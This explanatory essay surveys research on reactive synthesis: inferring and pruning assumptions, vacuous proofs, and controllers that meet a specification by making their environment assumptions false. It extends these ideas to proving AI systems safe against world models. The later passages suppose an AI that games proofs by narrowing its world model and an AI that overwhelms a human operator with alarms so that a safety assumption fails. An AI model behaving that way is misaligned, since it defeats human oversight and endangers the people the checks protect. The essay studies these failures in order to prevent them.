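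Alur and colleagues demonstrate this on an extended version of the request and cancel example, in which the cancel signal is called "clear". The system must also issue a "valid" grant infinitely often, and a grant can't be valid while clear is on. In the first counterstrategy, the environment keeps request and clear on all the time. One way to exclude this is to assume that request is off infinitely often, but the environment then has a second counterstrategy, in which clear stays on while request changes.

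One repair the tool eventually proposes has two parts: clear is never on while request is on, and clear is never on while request is off. Each part looks modest on its own, but together they forbid the environment from ever turning clear on, which Alur and colleagues acknowledge may not be what the designer wants. A less drastic proposal assumes that request is off infinitely often and that, whenever request is off, clear is off at that step and the next.

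### Making the proof succeed

The experiment with the AMBA bus shows best what such a search can and can't do. Alur and colleagues deleted the assumption that the slaves' ready signal comes on infinitely often, which made the specification unrealizable, and ran their tool to see what it would propose. One of its proposals was the deleted assumption. Another was a pair of rules:

- If the slave is ready, master 0 does not request the bus at the next step.
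- If the slave is not ready, master 0 does not request the bus at the next step.

So from the second step on, master 0 never requests the bus. This also makes the specification realizable, since the arbiter has fewer requests to handle.

The tool accepts both proposals as solutions because each is consistent with the other assumptions and allows synthesis to succeed. They differ in that ARM's standard requires slaves to become ready, while no standard stops a master from using the bus, but the tool has no access to that information. It finds assumptions that make the proof succeed without testing whether they are true. Alur and colleagues judge the first proposal the best, and they expect users to validate whatever the tool suggests.

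Judging assumptions by whether synthesis succeeds also favors strong ones. A stronger assumption allows fewer environments, so a system that met its guarantees under the weaker assumption still meets them. Strengthening an assumption therefore never makes a realizable specification unrealizable, but it does make the assumption more likely to be false. Researchers counter this by preferring weak assumptions, and Alur and colleagues' tool finds the weakest ones of each form for the signals the user selects. Selecting fewer signals keeps the formulas readable but tends to make the assumptions stronger. For example, the tool can propose that clear is never on without a request if the user selects both the clear and request signals, but if the user selects only clear, it can only propose the stronger assumption that clear is never on.

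An assumption's weakness is only a rough guide to whether it is true. "The ready signal comes on infinitely often" is weaker than "the ready signal is always on", but a slave that crashes violates both.

The mistake may also lie in the guarantees. Alur and colleagues take the lift specification described earlier, in which the lift may go up only if somebody has pressed a button, and add the requirement that it visit every floor infinitely often. The environment wins by never pressing a button. The tool proposes assuming either that somebody presses a button infinitely often or that every step without a pressed button is followed by a step with one. The first is more reasonable, as the researchers say. But a designer might prefer to let the lift move without a call, or to drop the new requirement, since there is little reason for an unused lift to visit every floor. The tool can't suggest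 either change because it only adds assumptions.

More powerful search gives the designer more repairs to judge. *Symbolic Repairs for GR(1) Specifications* (2019) rightly treats unrealizability as a major challenge for GR(1) and introduces two further algorithms for inferring assumptions. The first can suggest many different repairs for the same specification, but the designer still has to find out which of them describe the environment.

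### Assumptions that synthesis does not need

Repairing a specification one counterstrategy at a time can also leave redundant assumptions behind. *Minimal Assumptions Refinement for GR(1) Specifications* (Cavezza, Alrajeh and György, 2019) gives an example with the same request, clear and grant signals, where the first assumption becomes redundant once the tool adds a second. If clear never comes on, the system can issue a valid grant at every second step, however many requests arrive, so it no longer matters whether request is ever off.

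People also write unnecessary assumptions. Shalom and Maoz (2023), in *Which of My Assumptions are Unnecessary for Realizability*, found them to be "highly prevalent" in benchmark specifications from the literature. Their method computes an assumptions core, a subset of the assumptions that is enough to make the specification realizable, but no longer enough if any one is removed. Synthesis then uses the core with all the original guarantees.

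An unneeded assumption can do harm. The basic arbiter is realizable without any assumptions, but suppose the designer adds one anyway, that the two clients never ask at the same moment. Synthesis may now produce a copying machine like the one described earlier, which passes each request straight to the matching grant and so grants both clients at once if they ask together. The assumption wasn't needed for realizability, and adding it has lost the guarantee in some environments where it could have held.

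Shalom and Maoz call controllers of this kind inflexible and fragile. In their experiments, controllers synthesized from the core were more general, in that they could reach more states, and they took less memory to represent. Removing the unnecessary assumptions also reduced total synthesis time in almost all cases, even counting the time needed to find them.

But "unnecessary" here means unnecessary for realizability, and an unnecessary assumption can still be true and useful. If the clients never make requests at the same time, the copying machine is the better arbiter because it responds without delay. There may also be several cores. In the example with in₁ and in₂, a designer who assumes that both signals will come needs only one of those assumptions, and the method may drop either. If only in₂ ever comes, a core that keeps F in₁ is minimal, but its assumption is false. Shalom and Maoz's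 method is useful because it reduces the number of assumptions that someone has to justify, but it does not justify the ones it keeps.

### Assumptions that exclude only failures

In *Permissive Assumptions in Logical Controller Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, which builds on *Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis*, Nayak (2026) asks for assumptions that are sufficient, implementable, and permissive. An assumption is sufficient if the system can win when the environment complies, implementable if the environment can comply whatever the system does, and permissive if it allows every run on which the guarantees hold.

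Most of the assumptions in the request and cancel example are not permissive. G ¬cancel excludes all runs with a cancellation, including those on which every request still gets its grant. GF ¬cancel excludes a run with no requests on which cancel stays on forever, even though no request goes ungranted. The fourth formula in the table, G(req → X F (¬cancel ∨ grant)), is permissive. If every request on a run gets a grant, then grant is on at some step after each request, so the run satisfies the formula.

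When a permissive assumption fails on a run, the guarantees fail too, so the assumption excludes no harmless behaviour. We can't ask much more of an assumption derived from the specification alone, but its being permissive doesn't show that the environment will stop cancelling.

Nayak's algorithm expresses permissive assumptions as restrictions on the environment's moves. These restrictions forbid some moves and allow others only finitely often. They can also require the environment to take at least one move from a group infinitely often if the game keeps returning to the states where those moves start. In some cases, this requirement applies only if a further condition holds. The algorithm runs in polynomial time in the size of the game. *Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis* reported that it was faster than earlier approaches and produced better assumptions.

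The main application is to systems with several components, where one component's assumption becomes a requirement on another. The designers can then make the assumption true by building the other component to satisfy it. Permissiveness matters a lot here because an assumption that is too narrow could rule out the only behaviour that suits both components.

People are harder to include in such an arrangement. One of Nayak's examples is an industrial robot whose controller relies on workers staying out of its workspace while it operates, and no algorithm can synthesize the workers' behavior. Nayak's framework for human-robot interaction lets the robot adapt to what people do and ask for their cooperation when it can't make progress otherwise. This is sensible, but it still depends on somebody responding.

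### Narrowing a world model until the proof passes

Engineers add assumptions after failed proofs in hardware verification too, where the circuit already exists. *Mining Missing Assumptions from Counter-Examples* reports that such proofs often fail even though the design is correct, mostly because the model allows inputs it should exclude. Its method generates several counterexamples to the same property, extracts relevant behaviours, and gives the user a few candidate assumptions to review. Adding an assumption is often the right response to a failed proof, so a rule against it would make little sense.

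A developer who wants to prove an AI system safe relative to a world model would be in a similar position. This is an inference from synthesis and hardware verification, not an observation of AI developers. If the proof for a self-driving car fails because pedestrians may step out suddenly, the developer can slow the car down or remove those pedestrians from the model. Either change may produce a valid proof, but only slowing the car makes it safer.

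The problem could be worse for AI than for synthesis. A reviewer can question a new assumption in a GR(1) specification because it is a line of text, but a change to the training data could narrow a learned world model in the same way without leaving a formula to review. If an AI system writes both the world model and the proof, and its developers reward it for proofs that pass, the reward favors assumptions that let the proof pass, as assumption mining does, but possibly without a user who checks the result.

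A failed proof can at least give us a specific question to investigate. If the verifier returns a run in which a pedestrian steps out two metres in front of the car, someone can check accident records and traffic footage to see if this happens before deciding whether to change the car or the model.

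## How can a correct proof say nothing about the system?

A failed proof usually comes with a run that someone can investigate. When a proof succeeds, Ben-David and Kupferman point out in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results*, most model checkers provide no further information, even though errors may still hide in the model or the specification. Take the arbiter's response rule,

G(r1 → F g1)

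and a system in which client 1 never makes a request. No request goes unanswered, because there are none, so the rule holds. It would hold just as well if the arbiter were unable to issue a grant. The formula is vacuously true, and a proof of it is correct but tells the engineer nothing about how the arbiter handles requests.

This can easily happen by accident. If an engineer forgets to connect the request line in the model, every property about requests passes.

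### Contradictory assumptions

In a specification of the form Ass → Gua, the most drastic kind of vacuity comes from assumptions that contradict each other. Suppose a designer writes two lines about client 1:

- G(r1 → X r1): if a request is on, it is still on at the next step
- GF r1 ∧ GF ¬r1: the client requests infinitely often and pauses infinitely often

Each line looks reasonable, but no sequence of inputs satisfies both. The designer wanted the first line to mean that a request stays on until the grant arrives, but left out the grant. As written, a request that comes on once stays on forever, so the client can never pause again. A client that never makes a request violates the second line. Ass is therefore false on every run, and Ass → Gua is true of every system, whatever Gua is. The designer could replace the guarantees with "both grants are always on" and the specification would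 still be realizable.

A GR(1) tool, which uses a stricter form of the implication, would still enforce mutual exclusion here, because the client can obey the first line forever. But the resulting circuit could leave every request unanswered. Either way, synthesis succeeds and returns a circuit, so nothing prompts the designer to recheck the assumptions.

Contradictions can be harder to spot than this. Tomb and Joshi (2025), in *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification*, give an example in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A search function has no code yet, only a contract stating that it returns a position strictly between two given positions. A caller passes in 0 and 1. No whole number lies strictly between them, so the contract is contradictory for this call. Dafny then proves that a list containing only 42 and 43 has the value 45 at the returned position,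 and by default it gives no warning.

The usual way to look for a contradiction is to try to prove something false. Several verification tools insert "assert false" at various points in a program. If the verifier can prove it, either the specification is contradictory or the program never reaches that point. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a similar check for Lean, which replaces a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and reruns the old proof. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the hypotheses are contradictory. The Lean check finds a contradiction only if the old proof used it.

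For Ass → Gua, the equivalent test replaces Gua with "false". If a system still passes, none of its runs satisfies all the assumptions. Either the assumptions contradict each other, or the system itself prevents them from all holding.

Tomb and Joshi's method records which statements a proof used. If a proof never used its goal, it must have relied on a contradiction. They ran the method on four Dafny code bases and got about 700 warnings, most of them about redundant assumptions and assertions. Some of the contradictions were deliberate, since programmers sometimes write proofs by contradiction. But 69 warnings, all in one project, came from an inconsistency, since fixed, in the background axioms that Dafny generates. So even a careful programmer may rely on contradictory premises that someone else supplied.

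### Replacing part of a formula

Vacuity is usually less extreme than this, and only part of the formula is irrelevant. Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM gave the first formal treatment in the 1990s, and Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi generalized it. Their test replaces one part of the formula at a time and checks whether the system still satisfies the result. To make the formula stronger, it replaces a part under an even number of negations with "false" and a part under an odd number with "true". (The left side of an arrow counts as negated, because p → q means ¬p ∨ q.) If the system satisfies the stronger formula, the replaced part made no difference, and the system satisfies the original vacuously.

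For the response rule G(r1 → F g1), the test gives two formulas:

| Replacement | Resulting formula | What it means if the system satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| g1 becomes "false" | G ¬r1 | Client 1 never makes a request |
| r1 becomes "true" | GF g1 | Client 1 gets grants infinitely often, whether or not it asks |

The arbiter that ignores requests and alternates its grants satisfies GF g1, so by this definition it satisfies the response rule vacuously. That may be acceptable. Ben-David and Kupferman discuss a traffic light that turns green at regular intervals whether or not a car is waiting. A vacuity checker will flag the rule "every car eventually gets a green light", even though every car does get one.

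Too many warnings like this one make designers ignore vacuity reports altogether. Ben-David and Kupferman therefore rank the warnings by the probability that a random run satisfies the stronger formula. In a random run, each signal is on or off with probability ½ at each step. The lower the probability, the more suspicious the result. The chance of no request in n steps is 2⁻ⁿ, so G ¬r1 has probability 0, while GF g1 has probability 1. The ranking matches intuition here, and a tool can estimate the probabilities quickly from the structure of the formula.

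Beer and colleagues reported that typically about 20% of formulas pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that such passes always point to a real problem in the design, its specification or its environment. The 20% figure comes from their experience at one company, not from a controlled study. The "always" is too strong, since *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, reports that studies have found engineers don't consider every vacuity a problem.

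### Vacuity without a system

The test so far works only on an existing system, and its result depends on that system. The alternating arbiter satisfies the response rule vacuously, but an arbiter that grants the bus only on request satisfies it non-vacuously. In synthesis there is no system yet, so a designer needs to know whether the specification itself is at fault.

Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues, in *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, call a specification inherently vacuous if replacing one of its parts yields an equivalent formula. They prove that this is the same as saying that every system that satisfies the specification does so vacuously. For example,

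G(busy → F grant) ∧ G(¬busy → F grant)

is equivalent to GF grant, so busy is irrelevant. Nobody would write this on purpose, but it can arise when several people write different parts of a specification. One person specifies what must happen in the first mode of operation, another specifies the second, and a third adds that the system is always in one of the two modes.

A small mistake in temporal logic can even produce a formula that holds on every run of every system. To express "once the error signal is on, it stays on", a novice might write G(error → (error U error)). But φ U ψ is true whenever ψ is true now, so this formula can never be false. The correct version is G(error → X error).

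Fisman and colleagues cite an experiment on a real hardware block whose specification had 50 formulas. In one set of 17, nine were redundant. Maoz and Shalom (2020), in *Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications*, looked for the problem more systematically by defining several types of vacuity for GR(1), including elements that add nothing and values that a variable can never take. They reduced detection to checking whether LTL formulas are satisfiable, and computed a "vacuity core" to locate the cause of each case. They found that vacuities were common in benchmark specifications from the literature, and that removing vacuous elements could make synthesis considerably faster.

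The rest of the specification already implies a vacuous assumption in this sense, so deleting it doesn't change which systems are correct. Deleting one of the unnecessary assumptions that Shalom and Maoz studied later does change this, because the system must then handle more environments.

The check is affordable relative to synthesis, since for LTL it has the same worst-case complexity as synthesis itself.

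### Asking for a witness

A specification can be free of inherent vacuity and still have vacuous solutions, as the arbiter shows. Bloem, Chockler and colleagues (2021), in *Vacuity in synthesis*, therefore changed what the synthesis tool has to produce. For a specification φ, every run must satisfy φ as before. In addition, for each basic part ψ of φ there must be at least one run on which ψ matters:

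A φ ∧ E ¬φ[ψ ← ⊥] for every ψ

Here A means "on all runs", E means "on some run", and φ[ψ ← ⊥] is the stronger formula from the replacement test. The run that E requires is called an interesting witness. Designers can't require such a run in LTL, which only describes what must hold on every run.

For the basic arbiter, ordinary synthesis produced the two-state machine that alternates grants. The new method also required a run that violates GF g1 and another that violates GF g2. It produced another two-state machine, which can leave the grant with one client forever. Because the response rules still apply, the machine can do this only when the other client has stopped making requests. The grants now depend on the requests, although no formula requires them to.

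The method has an interesting consequence for assumptions, which follows from the definition. If φ is Ass → Gua and the replaced part belongs to Gua, the witness must satisfy

Ass ∧ ¬Gua[ψ ← ⊥]

so it has to be a run on which all the assumptions hold. If the assumptions are contradictory, there is no such run, and the tool can't return a circuit. Nor can it if the assumptions are consistent but imply that client 1 never makes a request, because then no witness shows that the rule about answering client 1 does any work. The mined assumptions that stopped master 0 from using the AMBA bus after the first step came close to this.

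Bloem and colleagues tested their tool by removing parts of published specifications. The systems it synthesized from the remaining parts also satisfied the full specifications. This is encouraging, but the researchers acknowledge that it's hard to prove that the method captures what users want, especially since nobody in industry specifies real systems for synthesis. There also isn't always a single best system. Some specifications have several incomparable least vacuous systems, and others allow an endless series of systems, each with more witnesses than the last, so the user decides when to stop.

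### Specifications written by language models

Engineers increasingly let language models write specifications, and several studies from 2026 measured how often the results are empty.

Mali and Karfa (2026), in *LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation*, examined two tools that use language models to write assertions (properties for a verifier to check) about hardware designs:

| Design | Tool | Assertions | Vacuous |
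|---|---|---|---|
| i2c | SANGAM | 245 | 72 (29%) |
| i2c | AssertionForge | 256 | 58 (23%) |
| GA_68 | SANGAM | 180 | 39 (22%) |
| GA_68 | AssertionForge | 224 | 75 (33%) |

Overall, 27% of the assertions were vacuous, compared with the 20% Beer and colleagues gave for hardware engineers in a very different setting. Mali and Karfa blame signal names that don't exist in the circuit. If an assertion begins "whenever tmp is on" and the circuit has no signal called tmp, the condition may never come true. One of their examples, for an adder, states that whenever tmp is on, the lowest bit of the sum is the opposite of the correct value. The vacuous assertions also inflated the coverage scores that engineers use to judge whether they have checked enough of a design.

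*TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) tested 300 specifications of whole systems, written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 in TLA+, a language for describing concurrent and distributed systems. Only 30 passed the model checker, and the others often failed because the models had to guess names that the checker expected. Of the 30 that passed, nine described a system that never left its initial state and another nine checked only that variables had values of the right type, which leaves 12 meaningful passes. Models newer than these 2025 ones would probably pass more often, but a higher pass rate wouldn't by itself show that a larger share of the passes were meaningful.

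Mathematics has the same problem. *Lean-GAP* (2026), a dataset of graduate algebra problems in Lean, lists ways in which a formal statement can be trivially true. In the crudest one, the theorem's conclusion is "True". The triviality is harder to notice when the statement looks complete but an earlier definition sets the central concept to "True". Lean accepts these theorems because their proofs are valid.

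Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited five Lean benchmarks and their variants, about 10,000 problems in all, and found 398 defects that a machine could certify. Half of the defects were improper axioms, many others were false statements, and the same problem can appear in several variants, so these figures don't give a vacuity rate. But some theorems had contradictory hypotheses. One assumed that a number N was the smallest period of a sequence, but the formal definition of "period" made it trivial to prove that a smaller one existed, so any conclusion followed, including the theorem's.

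AI provers are good at finding such proofs. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recount how Aristotle, an AI system for theorem proving, solved one of Paul Erdős's problems by proving a formal version that was weaker than Erdős intended. No one had noticed the error until Aristotle found the trivial proof. Provers are therefore useful for finding bad specifications, if somebody reads the proof and doesn't just record a success.

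Reading a theorem's statement may not be enough to catch contradictory hypotheses. *Beyond LLM Judge* reports a formalized theorem about the zeros of Fresnel integrals, functions used in optics. The theorem seemed faithful to the original when translated back into ordinary language, but a review of the proof revealed that two of the hypotheses contradicted each other.

### Consistent, relevant and false

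A vacuity check compares a specification with itself or with a model of the system, so it can't detect an assumption that is consistent but false. For example, the assumption that pedestrians never step into the road suddenly is false but consistent with the rest of the specification. Under this assumption, pedestrians still use crossings, the car still has to brake for them, and every part of the specification affects the outcome, so the proof is not vacuous.

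*ProofPatch* (2026), a tool for reviewing Lean statements, shows how much such checks can miss. It looks for counterexamples, contradictory hypotheses and hypotheses that a theorem doesn't need. The checks for counterexamples and contradictions flagged 47 statements as faulty, 45 of them correctly, a precision of 96%. But they found only 5 to 8% of the statements that failed to match the original mathematics. The others were true and consistent but about the wrong thing, for instance because of a misplaced quantifier, and only a comparison with the informal text could reveal that. The percentage would differ for other kinds of specification, but a clean result from a vacuity checker is weak evidence that a specification is right.

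Specifications written by language models can also have a fault other than vacuity. If a model sees the code while writing the specification, it may describe what the code does instead of what it should do. Such a specification can be precise, and every part of it can matter. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined cases where a generated specification accepted an incorrect program. The code had misled GPT-5.5 in 82% of its cases, and the specification was merely too weak in fewer. Similarly, Mali and Karfa had a language model write 14 assertions from an adder with a deliberate bug, and only five held for the correct adder.

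### What a check on a world model would have to show

Researchers designed these tests for logical formulas, programs and theorems, so applying them to the world models of guaranteed safe AI is an extrapolation. Most of the ideas still carry over quite directly.

The check would first have to show that the world model is consistent, meaning that it always allows at least one probability distribution over outcomes for every action the AI can take. If the set of distributions for some action is empty, the AI is "safe under all of them" only because there are none, just as an arbiter that receives no requests answers every request. An optimizer searching for a policy that passes might even favour that action.

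The check must also show that the model contains the situations the specification is about. For a self-driving car, the developer should be able to produce a run in which a pedestrian steps in front of the car and the car avoids a collision. When the specification is probabilistic, showing that such a run is possible isn't enough. Suppose the specification allows a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a pedestrian per trip, and the model puts the chance of anyone getting in the way at one in a billion. A car without brakes would then meet the specification. The check must therefore also report the probability the model assigns to each hazard.

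The car without brakes suggests also testing the proof by replacing the AI instead of part of the formula. If the verifier also certifies an obviously dangerous policy, the certificate doesn't depend on the AI's behaviour. Tomb and Joshi's analysis does this on a smaller scale by identifying code that a programmer could change arbitrarily without making verification fail.

None of this would be easy to compute for a learned world model, but a developer could at least search for witness runs by simulation, and human reviewers could then examine them. The developer could also check whether the model allows accidents that have really happened. If it rules one out, the model is wrong, even if the proof is meaningful.

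## Can a system meet its specification by making its assumptions false?

Assumptions can be consistent with each other and still fail on every run because the system keeps them from holding. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a coach who promises to win a match, assuming that no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning, or by injuring a player a few minutes before the end. Both satisfy the formula Ass → Gua.

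### An arbiter that never grants

Their formal example has one client, with a request signal r and a grant signal g:

(GF r ∧ G(r → X(¬r W g))) → G(r → X g)

The first assumption is that the client makes infinitely many requests. The second is that after a request, the client doesn't make another until it receives a grant. The guarantee is that a grant comes one step after every request.

The designer has in mind a machine that answers each request at the next step. But a machine that keeps g off forever also satisfies the formula, because the client then can't satisfy both assumptions, whatever it does:

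| What the client does | Which assumption fails |
|---|---|
| It never makes a request | GF r, because there are no requests |
| It makes one request and waits for the grant | GF r, because the wait never ends |
| It makes a request and later asks again | G(r → X(¬r W g)), because no grant came in between |

Ass → Gua is therefore true in every row, including the two in which requests go unanswered. Checking the assumptions for contradictions doesn't reveal this problem, because the client can obey both assumptions forever if a grant follows each request.

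GR(1) tools reject this machine because, under their stricter reading of the implication, the system may not be the first to break a safety property. Suppose the client makes a request at step 0 and then waits. At step 1 there is no grant, so the machine has violated the safety guarantee G(r → X g). The client has stopped making requests, but it has not broken a safety assumption, because GF r is a liveness assumption, which no finite run can violate.

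This protection disappears if the designer relaxes the guarantee to the liveness property G(r → F g), which no finite run can violate either. The machine that never grants then breaks no safety guarantee at any step, and because GF r fails over the infinite run, the machine is correct even under the stricter reading. This gap is serious because a system's purpose is often a liveness guarantee, such as serving clients or delivering cargo.

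Bloem and colleagues accept that this behaviour may be what the designer wants if the environment is an adversary. In a large modular design, however, the environment of one component is the rest of the system, and a component that meets its specification by stopping the others from working is useless. They therefore include cooperation with the environment among their goals for synthesis.

In this example the designer could delete the assumptions, since a machine that always keeps g on meets the guarantee against any client. If the assumptions were needed for some other reason, the designer could replace GF r with GF(r ∨ w), where w is an extra variable that is on while a request is unanswered. The client then complies by asking or by waiting. If the machine never answers a request, a client that waits still satisfies the assumptions, so the machine violates its specification.

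### Robots that stop trying

Assumptions about a robot's surroundings often describe what happens after the robot acts, so the robot's choices affect whether they hold. Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)*, met the problem on a real robot that had to carry cargo between stations. An early version of their specification included two assumptions:

- While the forklift stands still, the reading of its station sensor doesn't change.
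- If the forklift drives forward, it eventually leaves the station.

Both assumptions are reasonable, but in some situations the forklift stopped and never moved again. To find out why, the researchers had their synthesis tool label each transition of the controller with the reason for including it. The controller drove the forklift forward at a station and, if it was still there one step later, stopped it permanently. While the forklift stood still, the first assumption required the sensor to keep reading "station", so the second assumption could no longer hold and the controller no longer had to deliver anything.

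This controller had 80 states, few enough to trace by hand. Maoz and Ringert repaired the second assumption, and other assumptions in their final specification contain an explicit exception for the robot's own choices. One is that a loaded forklift driving forward eventually finds a station unless it stops or reverses. By the end of the project, the controllers had around 3,000 states and were too large to inspect by hand.

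A more recent case began with an attempt to make an assumption more accurate. Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026), in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, synthesized controllers for robots whose actions can fail. If the environment may make every attempt fail, no controller can guarantee that a delivery robot finishes its task, so the designer has to assume that repeated attempts eventually succeed. Write a for "the robot attempts a move" and c for "the move succeeds". The first formula to try is

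GF(a → X c)

This assumption is too weak, because every step without an attempt satisfies the part in brackets vacuously. If the robot logs each failure before trying again, there are infinitely many such steps, so the environment can satisfy the assumption while making every move fail.

The natural repair is to add a flag p that comes on with the first attempt and stays on until a move succeeds:

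GF(p → X c)

The logging steps no longer help the environment, because p stays on through them. But a move can succeed only if the robot attempts one, and the controller determines whether it does. If the robot stops attempting moves after one fails, p stays on forever and c never occurs, so the assumption is false.

The synthesis tool slugs produced a strategy of this kind for a simulated delivery robot. Conner and colleagues found that the strategy contained a three-state loop with no exit, in which the robot repeatedly tries to place an item and never attempts another move, so the delivery never finishes. The same assumption led to similar traps in a version of the task with doors and in a quadcopter controller.

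The flag p resembles the variable w that repaired the arbiter, but it has the opposite effect. The client complies by waiting while w is on, but while p is on, the environment can comply only by producing a successful move, which it can't do without the robot's help.

Conner and colleagues recommend dropping the assumption about success and instead guaranteeing that, infinitely often, either the robot reaches its goal or an action fails. The controller can then no longer meet its specification by making that assumption false, but the guarantee is weaker because endless failures satisfy it. The robot must keep reaching its goal only on runs where failures eventually stop. This specification is probably more realistic for an unreliable robot, because nobody had evidence that every action would eventually succeed.

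### Testing for well-separation

Uri Klein and Amir Pnueli called an environment "well-separated" if the system can't force its assumptions to fail, and researchers now apply the term to whole specifications. The standard test runs the synthesis algorithm after removing the system's initial conditions and safety guarantees and replacing its liveness guarantees with "false", which no run can satisfy. The system can then win only by making an assumption fail. If it can do so from at least one position that the environment can legally reach, the specification is not well-separated.

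Maoz and Ringert (2016) developed this test for GR(1) in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*. Their method distinguishes several cases, computes a strategy that shows how the system can force the violation, and finds a core, which is a minimal set of assumptions responsible for the problem. After evaluating the method on 79 specifications, they concluded that non-well-separation is common. *Spectra* (2019) presents a specification language and its tools, including an editor that offers all these analyses and highlights the core. Designers need such a tool because synthesis succeeds without warning them of the problem. In Ma'ayan and Maoz (2023), *Using Reactive Synthesis*, student teams often noticed the fault only when they ran the controller.

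A negative result means that some system could exploit the assumptions, though the synthesized one may not. For the delivery task with doors, Conner and colleagues tested five automatically generated specifications. None was well-separated, but three still produced controllers that passed an audit for loops from which the robot can't reach its goal. The audit examines the finished strategy, so it can catch an actual trap, and it runs in time linear in the strategy's size. However, a robot could pass the audit and still circle forever in a loop that has an exit it never takes.

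The test for well-separation can also take a long time. On a hand-written specification of the same task, it did not finish within a 12-hour limit, although checking realizability had taken about an hour.

*Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) points out that the assumptions may permit an input that can't occur where the system will operate. If the system can win after such an input only by forcing a violation of the assumptions, the designer may find that acceptable. A tool can find the positions where this happens, but someone who knows the real environment has to decide whether they matter.

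### Strategies that leave the environment a way to comply

Researchers have also kept the assumptions and changed what counts as a solution. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2018) motivates its method with two robots in a small maze. The maze has two rows of three cells, connected only through the middle column. Robot A, which the tool has to control, must visit the upper left and lower right cells infinitely often. Robot B belongs to the environment and is assumed to visit the lower left and upper right cells infinitely often. The robots can't occupy the same cell.

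Both robots can succeed simply by taking turns in the middle column. When Majumdar and colleagues ran slugs on this problem, it produced a different strategy. Robot A waits until B has gone to the upper row, then moves into the lower left cell and stays there forever. B can never visit that cell again, so the assumption fails and A no longer has to visit anything. If B doesn't start moving at once, A parks in the middle column, which has the same effect.

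Majumdar and colleagues rule this out by requiring the strategy to be non-conflicting, which means that at every point of every run, the environment can still continue in a way that satisfies its liveness assumptions. Once A has parked in the lower left cell for good, B has no such continuation, so the strategy doesn't qualify. This requirement is stricter than the vacuity method described earlier, which asks for an interesting witness. A witness is a single run on which the assumptions hold, and the system could block the environment on all the others.

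Like the demand for a witness, non-conflictingness can't be written as another LTL formula, because it depends on which other runs the strategy leaves open. It therefore needs a different synthesis algorithm, which nests four fixed-point computations instead of the three in ordinary GR(1) synthesis. The worst-case running time still grows with the square of the number of states. In the maze, the algorithm finds the strategy of taking turns.

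The main drawback is that a non-conflicting strategy may not exist even when the specification is realizable. The requirement is also fairly weak, because the environment only has to be able to comply, however awkward the system makes it. Robot A could leave B a single narrow opportunity on each round and still be non-conflicting. The designer then relies on the environment to take every opportunity it needs to comply.

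*Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications* (Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert, 2024) similarly describes a kind controller, which doesn't prevent the environment from satisfying any of its assumptions, even where it could. The paper also provides heuristics that detect non-well-separation faster than the full test, which can be slow.

Kind controllers don't always exist. In an extreme case based on an example by Chatterjee and colleagues, the guarantees are impossible to meet, and somebody adds the assumption F out, where out is one of the system's own outputs. The specification becomes realizable because the system can make the assumption false by keeping out off forever. Every controller that meets the specification has to do this, so none of them is kind. A designer who insists on kindness gets no controller, which is better here than getting one that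 meets none of its guarantees.

### Assumptions that an environment can enforce

F out is a strange assumption about an environment, because the environment cannot affect whether it holds. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore require that some implementation of the environment satisfy the assumption whatever the system does. A tool can test this by solving the synthesis problem with the roles of system and environment swapped. Bloem and colleagues consider a condition of this kind rather strong, since it excludes every assumption that requires any cooperation from the system.

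*Synthesis under Assumptions* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2018) defines an assumption as a non-empty set of environment strategies. The system must achieve its goal against every strategy in the set. A temporal formula represents the environment strategies that make it true whatever the system does, so it qualifies as an assumption only if at least one such strategy exists.

By this definition, the assumptions in the arbiter example don't count as an assumption. If the arbiter never grants anything, no client can both keep making requests and wait for a grant after each one. The set of strategies is therefore empty, and the designer has to write a different assumption. The version with GF(r ∨ w) passes because a client can make a request, wait as long as necessary, and make another after the grant.

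Once an assumption has passed, every system that ordinary synthesis produces for Ass → Gua achieves its goal against every environment strategy in the set, because those strategies keep the assumption true no matter what the system does. Some other systems also achieve the goal against the whole set without satisfying the implication. But if any such system exists, so does one that satisfies the implication, so designers can keep using their existing synthesis tools.

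A system can sometimes make an assumption false even when the environment has a strategy that enforces it. Take the assumption "if the robot ever enters the room, the light is on at every step, including the earlier ones". An environment can enforce this by never switching the light off. But if the light has been off for even one step, the assumption holds only as long as the robot stays out, and the robot can break it at any time by going in. *Proper Linear-time Specifications of Environment Behaviors in Nondeterministic Planning and Reactive Synthesis*, by Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, excludes such cases by accepting a formula only if every run that satisfies it could come from an environment strategy that enforces it. The paper shows that any other formula has a unique largest part that meets this standard, called its core, and that LTL can express the core too.

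This approach can require a lot of computation, because the method for full LTL starts by translating the formula into an automaton that can be doubly exponential in size. The designer may also have to accept a narrower assumption than the original. In the light example, the core leaves out the runs on which the environment met the assumption only because the robot happened to stay outside.

### When an AI's actions invalidate its world model

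Aminof and colleagues (2018) write that an agent that makes its assumption false "loses its model of the environment". The same can happen to an AI system that a developer has proved safe relative to a world model. The synthesis papers don't discuss guaranteed safe AI, so applying their results to it is an inference.

Suppose the safety proof for an AI that runs a chemical plant assumes that a human operator answers every alarm within one minute. If the AI raises two hundred alarms at once, the operator can't keep up and the assumption fails. An optimizer that searches for any policy satisfying Ass → Gua may find this one, as slugs found the blocked maze, even if nobody designed the AI to overwhelm people.

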